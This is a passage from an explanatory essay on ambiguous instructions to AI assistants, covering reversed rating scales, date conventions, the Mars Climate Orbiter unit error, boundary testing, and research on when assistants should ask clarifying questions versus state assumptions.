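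In early trials by Petridis and colleagues, some models reversed the scale and gave higher numbers to less likely events. The researchers therefore defined 0, 50 and 100 in the prompt and added, "A HIGHER number always means MORE likely to happen." With these instructions, most models gave "impossible" a score near zero every time.

Even with the definition, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was inconsistent when it also had to explain its answer. It gave "impossible" a score near zero in some runs and 50 in others, and in at least one run it estimated a 90% chance. The researchers didn't run the full test without the definition, so we can't tell how many reversals it prevented.

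### Restating the rules of the calendar

CivilTime-Bench, a November 2026 benchmark, measures what happens when a prompt spells out conventions about dates and times. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces it with the example that one minute after 1:59 am is 3:00 if the clocks go forward at 2:00. Other questions involve time zones, working days, the first day of the week and half-open time ranges.

The researchers asked the models each question twice, first with minimal instructions and then with a longer prompt that restated the rules of the calendar and the required format. They used a large set of questions generated by a program and a set of 500 that were more natural, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. Each cell in the table shows the result before and after they added the rules.

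| Model | Valid format, generated questions | Correct, generated questions | Correct, natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.3% → 96.4% | 17.8% → 26.8% | 12.0% → 30.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.6% → 97.8% | 40.8% → 35.8% | 28.0% → 45.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.2% → 51.3% | 18.4% → 8.4% | 10.2% → 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7% → 50.0% | 19.0% → 16.2% | 17.0% → 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95.0% → 86.4% | 57.3% → 50.4% | 57.8% → 63.0% |
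| GPT-5 nano | 100.0% → 99.6% | 76.9% → 78.0% | 73.2% → 73.0% |

(A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly repeated the question when it had minimal instructions, so there is no useful comparison.)

The longer prompt, which included the rules, often improved the format. With it, five of the six models gave more correct answers on the natural questions, but four of the six gave fewer on the generated questions.

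Some of the gains may come from writing dates in the right format rather than from understanding the calendar, since an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. On the natural questions, 54.0% of Phi-4's answers were in a valid format before the change, and all of them were afterwards. Among the valid answers, the share that were correct fell from about 52% to 45%. That may be because the extra valid answers were to harder questions, but Phi-4's improvement is at best weak evidence that it applied the rules.

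Worked examples helped the weaker models more than rules alone did. Qwen's score on the natural questions rose from 13.2% to 41.0% when the researchers added two solved questions of the same type to the longer prompt, and to 51.8% with eight. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight because more of its answers were missing, and the researchers counted those as wrong. Among the answers it gave, about 80% were correct with two examples and 82% with eight.

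This benchmark tested only small or older models, each once per condition. Its results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would handle the same rules.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because a program used the wrong unit. The two teams involved had a document that specified the right one, although people often tell the story as if they had never agreed on a unit.

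The Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters on its way to Mars, and each firing changed its path slightly. A ground program called "Small Forces" calculated the effect and wrote the results to a file for the navigators. The file's written specification required newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-force seconds. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies this failure to use metric units as the root cause of the spacecraft's loss.

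A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a thruster firing of 10 pound-force seconds is about 44.5 newton-seconds. The file listed that firing as 10, and the navigators' software read it as 10 newton-seconds. The software underestimated every firing by the same factor. The spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned, and NASA never heard from it again.

Each number in the file was plausible, so the machine misread the file without giving any warning. The specification could have exposed the error, but neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly, according to a later NASA safety message (2009). The investigators also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. During the flight, several anomalies suggested a software problem, but poor communication between the teams kept them from identifying it.

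This failure differs from those in the climate experiments, where many people interpreted a vague word differently from the definition in front of them. Here, no one had to interpret a vague word, and anyone who compared the file with the document would have found the mistake. A longer or clearer specification probably wouldn't have saved the spacecraft.

### Putting the unit into the data

Software can make some of these comparisons itself. In a program with unit types, a value includes its unit, such as 10 pound-force seconds. If a programmer adds it to a value in newton-seconds, the software either converts one of them or does not run. The programming language F# has this feature built in, and libraries add it to many other languages.

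The same idea works for ratings. A programmer can define safety scores and risk scores as separate types, so that a risk score of 8 must be converted to a safety score of 10 − 8 = 2 before it can go in a column of safety scores. In the COPD trial, the labels "programme" and "usual care" would have been harder to misread than 0 and 1.

Unit types alone might not have saved the orbiter, because the error passed from one program to another through a file. F# checks units before a program runs and then discards them, so a plain number in the program's output has no unit. The file needs to include the unit beside the number, and the program that reads it needs to reject a value without one. Even then, someone could type a figure in pounds and label it as newtons.

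For ranges, software can convert every notation to a single form. The database PostgreSQL does this for ranges of whole numbers and dates. A programmer can write the scores from 3 to 6 in any of the four forms that Dijkstra compared:

[3, 6]  (2, 6]  [3, 7)  (2, 7)

PostgreSQL stores the integer ranges [3, 6], [3, 7), (2, 6] and (2, 7) all as [3, 7), so two programs that read the range later can't disagree about whether it includes 6. It can't do the same for ranges of decimals, because there is no next number after 6 to use as the upper end.

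Storing every range in the same form doesn't show what the writer meant. PostgreSQL's function for creating a date range leaves out the end date unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Someone who enters 1 January and 31 January, expecting the whole month, will get an unambiguous range that ends on 30 January.

### Five cases that settle the request

An example can replace a rule if different readings would treat the example differently. A report from Thursday 3 December with a score of 5 is a useless example for the manager, because the assistant would send it under all 24 readings of the original request. The five cases below rule out all but one of those readings.

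| Case | Correct treatment | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| An incident on Monday 30 November | counts as last week | 16 |
| An incident on Sunday 6 December | counts as last week | 8 |
| A fire that could have killed someone | scores 0 | 4 |
| A report that scores 3 | send it | 2 |
| A report that scores 6 | send it | 1 |

The first case rules out the seven days up to the moment of asking, which began on Wednesday 2 December. The second rules out the week from Sunday to Saturday, which ended on 5 December. Five is also the smallest number of cases that can work, because four cases with two outcomes each can separate at most 2⁴ = 16 readings.

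The manager can put these cases in the request or hold them back and use them as a test. Programmers call this boundary value testing, and they use it because faults tend to cluster at the extremes of a program's input (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026, *Understanding on the Edge*). A good test often uses two nearly identical inputs that should produce different results. In one of the paper's examples, a program should accept an email address with one dot between two letters and reject the same address with two dots in a row. For the manager's range, the pairs are 2 and 3 at the bottom and 6 and 7 at the top.

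One well-chosen test case can be more effective than many random ones. Checking ten random days would probably not reveal that the query loses the sales of 31 January, but a single test sale on that afternoon certainly would.

The tester still has to know where the boundaries are and what should happen there. Akbarova and colleagues note that this is hard when a specification is incomplete or informal, as most requests are. They asked 27 software professionals to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of why certain pairs of inputs lie on a boundary, and 63.5% of the ratings were positive. But one explanation of a date boundary contained an invented claim. It also matters who supplies the correct answers, because an assistant who thinks the week starts on Sunday will write a test that confirms it.

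### Reading an instruction back

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch misheard numbers, but an exact repetition doesn't show that the pilot understood the instructions as the controller meant them.

A read-back is more useful when it describes a result in different words. The assistant could write, "I gave the forklift collision a 9 because it was the most dangerous incident of the week." A manager who thinks 10 is the safest score would see the problem at once, without reading the report.

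Petridis and colleagues tried a kind of read-back on their 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word that described this probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word and asked for a number. If the first number is x and the second is x̂, the error is

|x − x̂|

GPT-5.5's average error was 4.5 points, and GPT-5.4 nano's was 26.8. GPT-5.4 nano did slightly worse than a model that always answered 50, which would have an average error of about 25.

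If a model converts probabilities to words and back with little error, it uses the words consistently, but its readers may not use them in the same way. A model that describes 51% as "possible" and converts the word back to 51% gets a perfect score, even if the reader takes "possible" to mean 5%. The person who wrote the request therefore has to judge the read-back.

### When the definition needs a definition

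A sceptic could object that no definition is complete, because every definition uses words and numbers whose own boundaries the reader has to interpret.

A written definition can still be ambiguous. The IPCC's table defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) point out in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that readers can't tell whether "likely" stops at 90%. The IPCC later explained that it doesn't, so an event with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. The researchers suspect that most people would find this confusing.

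The American intelligence standard defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, so a probability of exactly 20% fits both, even though Wintle and colleagues chose the standard partly because they considered its ranges not to overlap.

CivilTime-Bench also departs from its own written format. According to *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, the benchmark's rules require two dots between the start and end of a time range and reserve two vertical bars for a clock time that occurs twice. But all 334 answers about ranges in the main set of generated questions use the bars, so the researchers had to make their scoring program treat the two symbols as equivalent.

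These unclear boundaries cause far less trouble than the lack of a written convention did. A probability of exactly 20% is rare, whereas without the standard, two readers could differ by 30 points in how they read an ordinary forecast. A reversed scale changes almost every score, while a dispute about borderline cases usually changes a few reports by a point.

But a new borderline case can also cause a serious misreading. Under the rewritten request, an incident scores 0 if "someone could have died". A person who slips on a wet staircase could die, so a strict assistant might give the report a 0, while the manager, who was thinking of fires and explosions, would give it an 8. The rule for undecided scores doesn't help, because the strict assistant is sure of its score.

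The manager and the assistant can look for such differences by separately scoring a few of the same reports and comparing the results. If reports are spread evenly over the scale, they have a 99% chance of finding a reversal by comparing just two. Subtler differences take more reports to find. If the two people disagree about "could have died" in one report out of five, they have a 33% chance of missing the disagreement with five reports and an 11% chance with ten.

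## When is it better to ask than to assume?

Comparing scores takes time, which the assistant could sometimes save by asking one question before starting. But an assistant who asked about every open choice would be exhausting to work with, and writers often have good reason to leave things out.

### The case for leaving things unsaid

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative effort with rules that people normally expect each other to follow. His two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. If someone repairing a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

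Grice doubted whether he needed a separate maxim against giving more information than required, since extra detail may only waste time. But he pointed out that listeners may look for a reason behind the detail and be misled. If everyone in an office works in London, a request that specifies "London time" might make an assistant wonder which reports come from abroad.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, make a mathematical case for leaving things out. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning by its entropy:

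H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Here P(m) is the probability of meaning m. Two equally likely meanings give an entropy of 1 bit. If the context makes one of them 95% likely, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, so the speaker has less to convey. An efficient language leaves out what the context supplies, so its words look ambiguous out of context. Ambiguity also lets people reuse words that are easy to say and understand. In English, German and Dutch, short and frequent words tend to have more meanings.

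The argument holds only if speakers and listeners encode meaning and use context in the same or very similar ways. Two offices with different conventions don't meet this condition, so context may make the assistant almost certain of the wrong reading.

Piantadosi and colleagues recognise that failed inferences cause problems, but think they are rare enough to ignore as an approximation. That seems reasonable for a word like "bat", but it is harder to justify for scales and dates, because misreadings of these can go unnoticed and so can't be counted.

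### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the default reading is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. The reader should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance of having misread a request, and asking would take two minutes of the manager's time. If the task is a rough draft that takes five minutes to redo, the expected loss from not asking is 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute, so the assistant should go ahead. If the task is to permanently delete records that would take 40 hours to replace, the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours, so the assistant should ask.

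The two tasks also differ greatly in how much doubt justifies a question. The break-even value of p is c / L, which is 40% for the draft and about 1 in 1,200 for the deletion. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, applies similar reasoning to an assistant that makes phone calls. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person.

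The loss depends on whether the user will notice a mistake and correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking first with acting and possibly being corrected. Suppose the manager would notice only half of the misread drafts, losing 5 minutes on each, and each unnoticed one would later waste an hour. The average loss per misread draft is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5 minutes. At a 20% chance of error, the expected loss is 6.5 minutes, so asking is now worthwhile even for the draft.

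Asking may also fail to settle the matter. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies AI agents that adapt to a user's preferences, allows for answers that are themselves wrong. If e is the chance of still having the wrong reading after asking, the rule becomes

(p − e) × L > c

The manager will answer "yes" to "Is 10 the top score?" whichever way the scale runs, so asking it doesn't make a misreading less likely. Asking "Does the most dangerous report get 0 or 10?" would settle the direction.

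The rule fails for a reader who doesn't notice the second reading, because they set p at zero, and p × L is then zero however large the loss. An assistant who has only ever used 10 for the worst incidents would calculate that there is no reason to ask, even before deleting records.

Feeling sure is therefore a poor basis for estimating p. A better basis would be a record of how often similar requests have gone wrong, or a checklist that treats any unlabelled scale as uncertain. When an action is irreversible, the reader can also start with L and look for other interpretations because a mistake would do so much harm.

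### Stating the assumption

Besides asking or proceeding silently, the assistant can do the work and state the assumption behind it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a misreading that nobody would notice without being told, and that would waste 60 minutes if left uncorrected. Asking a question takes three minutes. Reading a stated assumption takes 0.2 minutes, and the manager catches a wrong one 80% of the time. Redoing the work then takes five minutes.

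The expected cost of stating the assumption is

0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60) = 1.8 minutes

If the action is irreversible, catching the mistake afterwards saves nothing.

| Response | Expected cost if the work can be redone | Expected cost if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | 6.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Proceed and state the assumption | 1.8 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Ask first | 3.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

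If a manager asks for something based on "last week's reports", a stated assumption about the dates has to be specific enough for the manager to recognise a mistake. "I used last week's reports" repeats the ambiguity, while "I used the reports from Monday 30 November to Sunday 6 December" gives dates the manager can check.

### Research agents rarely ask

Deep research agents are AI systems that search for sources in many steps and write long reports. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how three of them respond when a question leaves out details.

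One study of what people omit from their questions looked at how three junior researchers reworded theirs after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population. Others were precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove these kinds of details from the questions in three benchmarks. They classed an agent's response as "Ask" if it asked for clarification, "Assume" if it stated an assumption and continued, and "Unaware" if it showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three benchmarks when all three kinds of detail were missing.

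| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 48.0–87.2% | 12.6–51.0% | 0.2–1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 54.7–74.3% | 7.6–32.6% | 12.6–18.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80.0–92.8% | 6.0–18.0% | 0.5–2.0% |

The researchers also removed each kind of detail separately. Unaware was the most frequent response in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and missing detail.

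Answers were much worse when the details were missing. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it met the needs of the original question. On the ResearchQA benchmark, Tongyi's average fell from 0.84 to 0.33, DR Tulu's from 0.79 to 0.29 and GPT-5.4's from 0.61 to 0.22. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%.

One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Across the agents' reports, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a user who checked the citations would probably have found no sign that the report answered a different question.

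The Unaware label is a little harsh, because a shortened question can be complete in itself. Someone who asks about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding gives no sign that they mean bleeding from the tonsils. Some missing details also made no difference. DR Tulu got full marks on a question about treating eczema whether or not it included the words "moderate-to-severe".

For three of the four kinds of omission, answers that stated an assumption (Assume) lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap (Unaware). Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents recognise mainly the more serious gaps. The experiment also scored only the first report, before a user could correct the assumption, so it didn't measure the main benefit of stating one.

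### Asking about the right detail

Missing details are easier to study in programming tasks because programs can be tested automatically. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 tasks. The deleted details included whether a range includes its ends, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, how to break ties and which unit to use.

In each round, a model could either ask one question or write the program. If the question matched a deleted detail, the model received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that the point was clear. On average, a model needed 1.65 questions per task to recover all the deleted details.

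| Model | Questions per task | Correct programs, full description | Correct programs, details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |

Most models asked too few questions. Gemini asked more than enough, but many of its questions were about the wrong things. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of tasks. Letting Claude reason at length before responding didn't help; it asked only 0.24 questions per task.

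Fang and colleagues also scored the questions from 0 to 1, giving more credit for asking about a missing detail early. The best average was 0.30, which may be too high, because a model that asks one correct question and then stops scores 1 even if two other details are still missing.

Some wrong programs came from plain mistakes rather than missing details. In one published example, the researchers deleted a sample answer from a task about palindromes, but the description still asked for the shortest palindrome. The model wrote a program that produced a longer one. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask better questions.

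Models are much better at noticing missing information when asked about it. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems that lacked up to four necessary facts and asked how many were missing. The models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked which facts they needed, no model named the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three.

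Asking "how many facts are missing?" suggests that some might be, whereas an ordinary request gives no such warning. This may explain why the models in this test seemed so much more alert to missing facts than the research agents.

Huang and colleagues also found that an unhelpful first question did little harm if the model followed it with a useful one. They compared conversations in which the first question was useful with those in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points.

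### Choosing a question by information gain

A system that can ask only a few questions needs a way to rank them. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In their example, a user asks a database to "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", and a model generates four queries.

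| Joined | Information shown | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 1 January 2020 | everything | sales | 0.4 |
| after 1 January 2020 | ID and name | sales | 0.2 |
| from 1 January 2021 | everything | sales | 0.2 |
| from 1 January 2021 | ID and name | sales or marketing | 0.2 |

The entropy of these four candidates is 1.92 bits. If the system asks about the date, there is a 60% chance that the first two candidates remain, with an entropy of 0.92 bits, and a 40% chance that the last two remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain is

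1.92 − (0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.97 bits

The same calculation gives 0.72 bits for a question about the department, so it is better to ask about the date. On 290 database questions for which the model had no clear favourite, this method gave correct results 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the next best method, a difference of about nine questions.

Information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. In the example, asking which columns to show gains 0.97 bits, the same as asking about the date. But a mistake about the date adds or omits everyone who joined in 2020, while a mistake about the columns only makes the table wider or narrower.

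The manager's request has the same problem. If the assistant considers all 24 readings equally likely, asking which ends of the range count gains 2 bits, because there are four possible answers. Asking about the week gains 1.58 bits, and asking about the direction of the scale gains 1 bit. Ranking the questions by information gain would put the ends first, although they affect only reports that score exactly 3 or 6. On a Sunday, choosing the wrong week could replace nearly all the reports.

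### Valuing questions by their effect on the result

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

value of asking = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result without it

For a request with one default reading and a reliable answer, this is p × L. For example, if someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table may hardly matter, but it matters much more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

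The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions before generating an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and had another model play the user. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description.

The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. But when it could decide for itself when to stop asking, it usually stopped too soon.

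In one test, 76 people each tried to reproduce a photograph and could answer up to 15 questions per picture. They answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photographs. People also finished faster with the trained assistant, in 440 seconds instead of 534, but the questions and answers were longer, at 267 words per conversation instead of 195.

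This is good evidence that better questions can reduce the number a person has to answer. It is weaker evidence that the assistant learned which details matter most, because the training reward counted every hidden detail equally. (The researchers did hide important details more often.)

### When sampled answers agree

A system can also generate several answers and ask a question only if they differ, as GPT-4.1 mini did in simulated conversations. If the system generates ten programs and three follow another reading, it might estimate p at 30%.

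But if semantic collapse makes all ten programs use the same wrong reading, the estimate of p is zero and the system doesn't ask, no matter how low its threshold is.

The same thing could happen in the database example. All four candidates look for people in particular departments, but Qiu and colleagues mention elsewhere that "in sales" could also refer to a job title. A system that asks only about differences between these four candidates would never raise that possibility.

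Disagreement can also trigger pointless questions. Qiu and colleagues detect differences by comparing the queries' text. If a database stores whole dates, "after 31 December 2020" and "from 1 January 2021" select the same people, but their wording differs, so they would trigger a question. Comparing the queries' results would avoid this, though it could also miss a real difference that doesn't affect the current data.

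A developer can add readings that the model didn't produce, such as those from a checklist or from earlier users' corrections. The system could then ask about an unlabelled scale even if all ten of the model's answers agree. But it would also ask many users who had no other reading in mind.

### The cost of too many questions

An agent that asks too readily can make users repeat what they have already said. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an AI agent that sets up calculations for engineering designs. The agent asked 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were already complete.

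Limiting the agent to asking about details it had marked as assumptions removed these questions but also lost three correct results. The agent hadn't asked about some of the details it had marked. Requiring it to settle every important assumption might solve this problem, but the researchers haven't tested that.

Users may not answer many questions. In the image experiment, people could answer up to 15 questions per picture and were offered a bonus to encourage them, but the median number answered was three. An assistant that saves its most important question for fifth will often not get to ask it.

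Clarifying questions can also make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of people using language models. A manager who has just explained which day the week starts on may therefore be less likely to check the scores, even if the assistant has the scale backwards.
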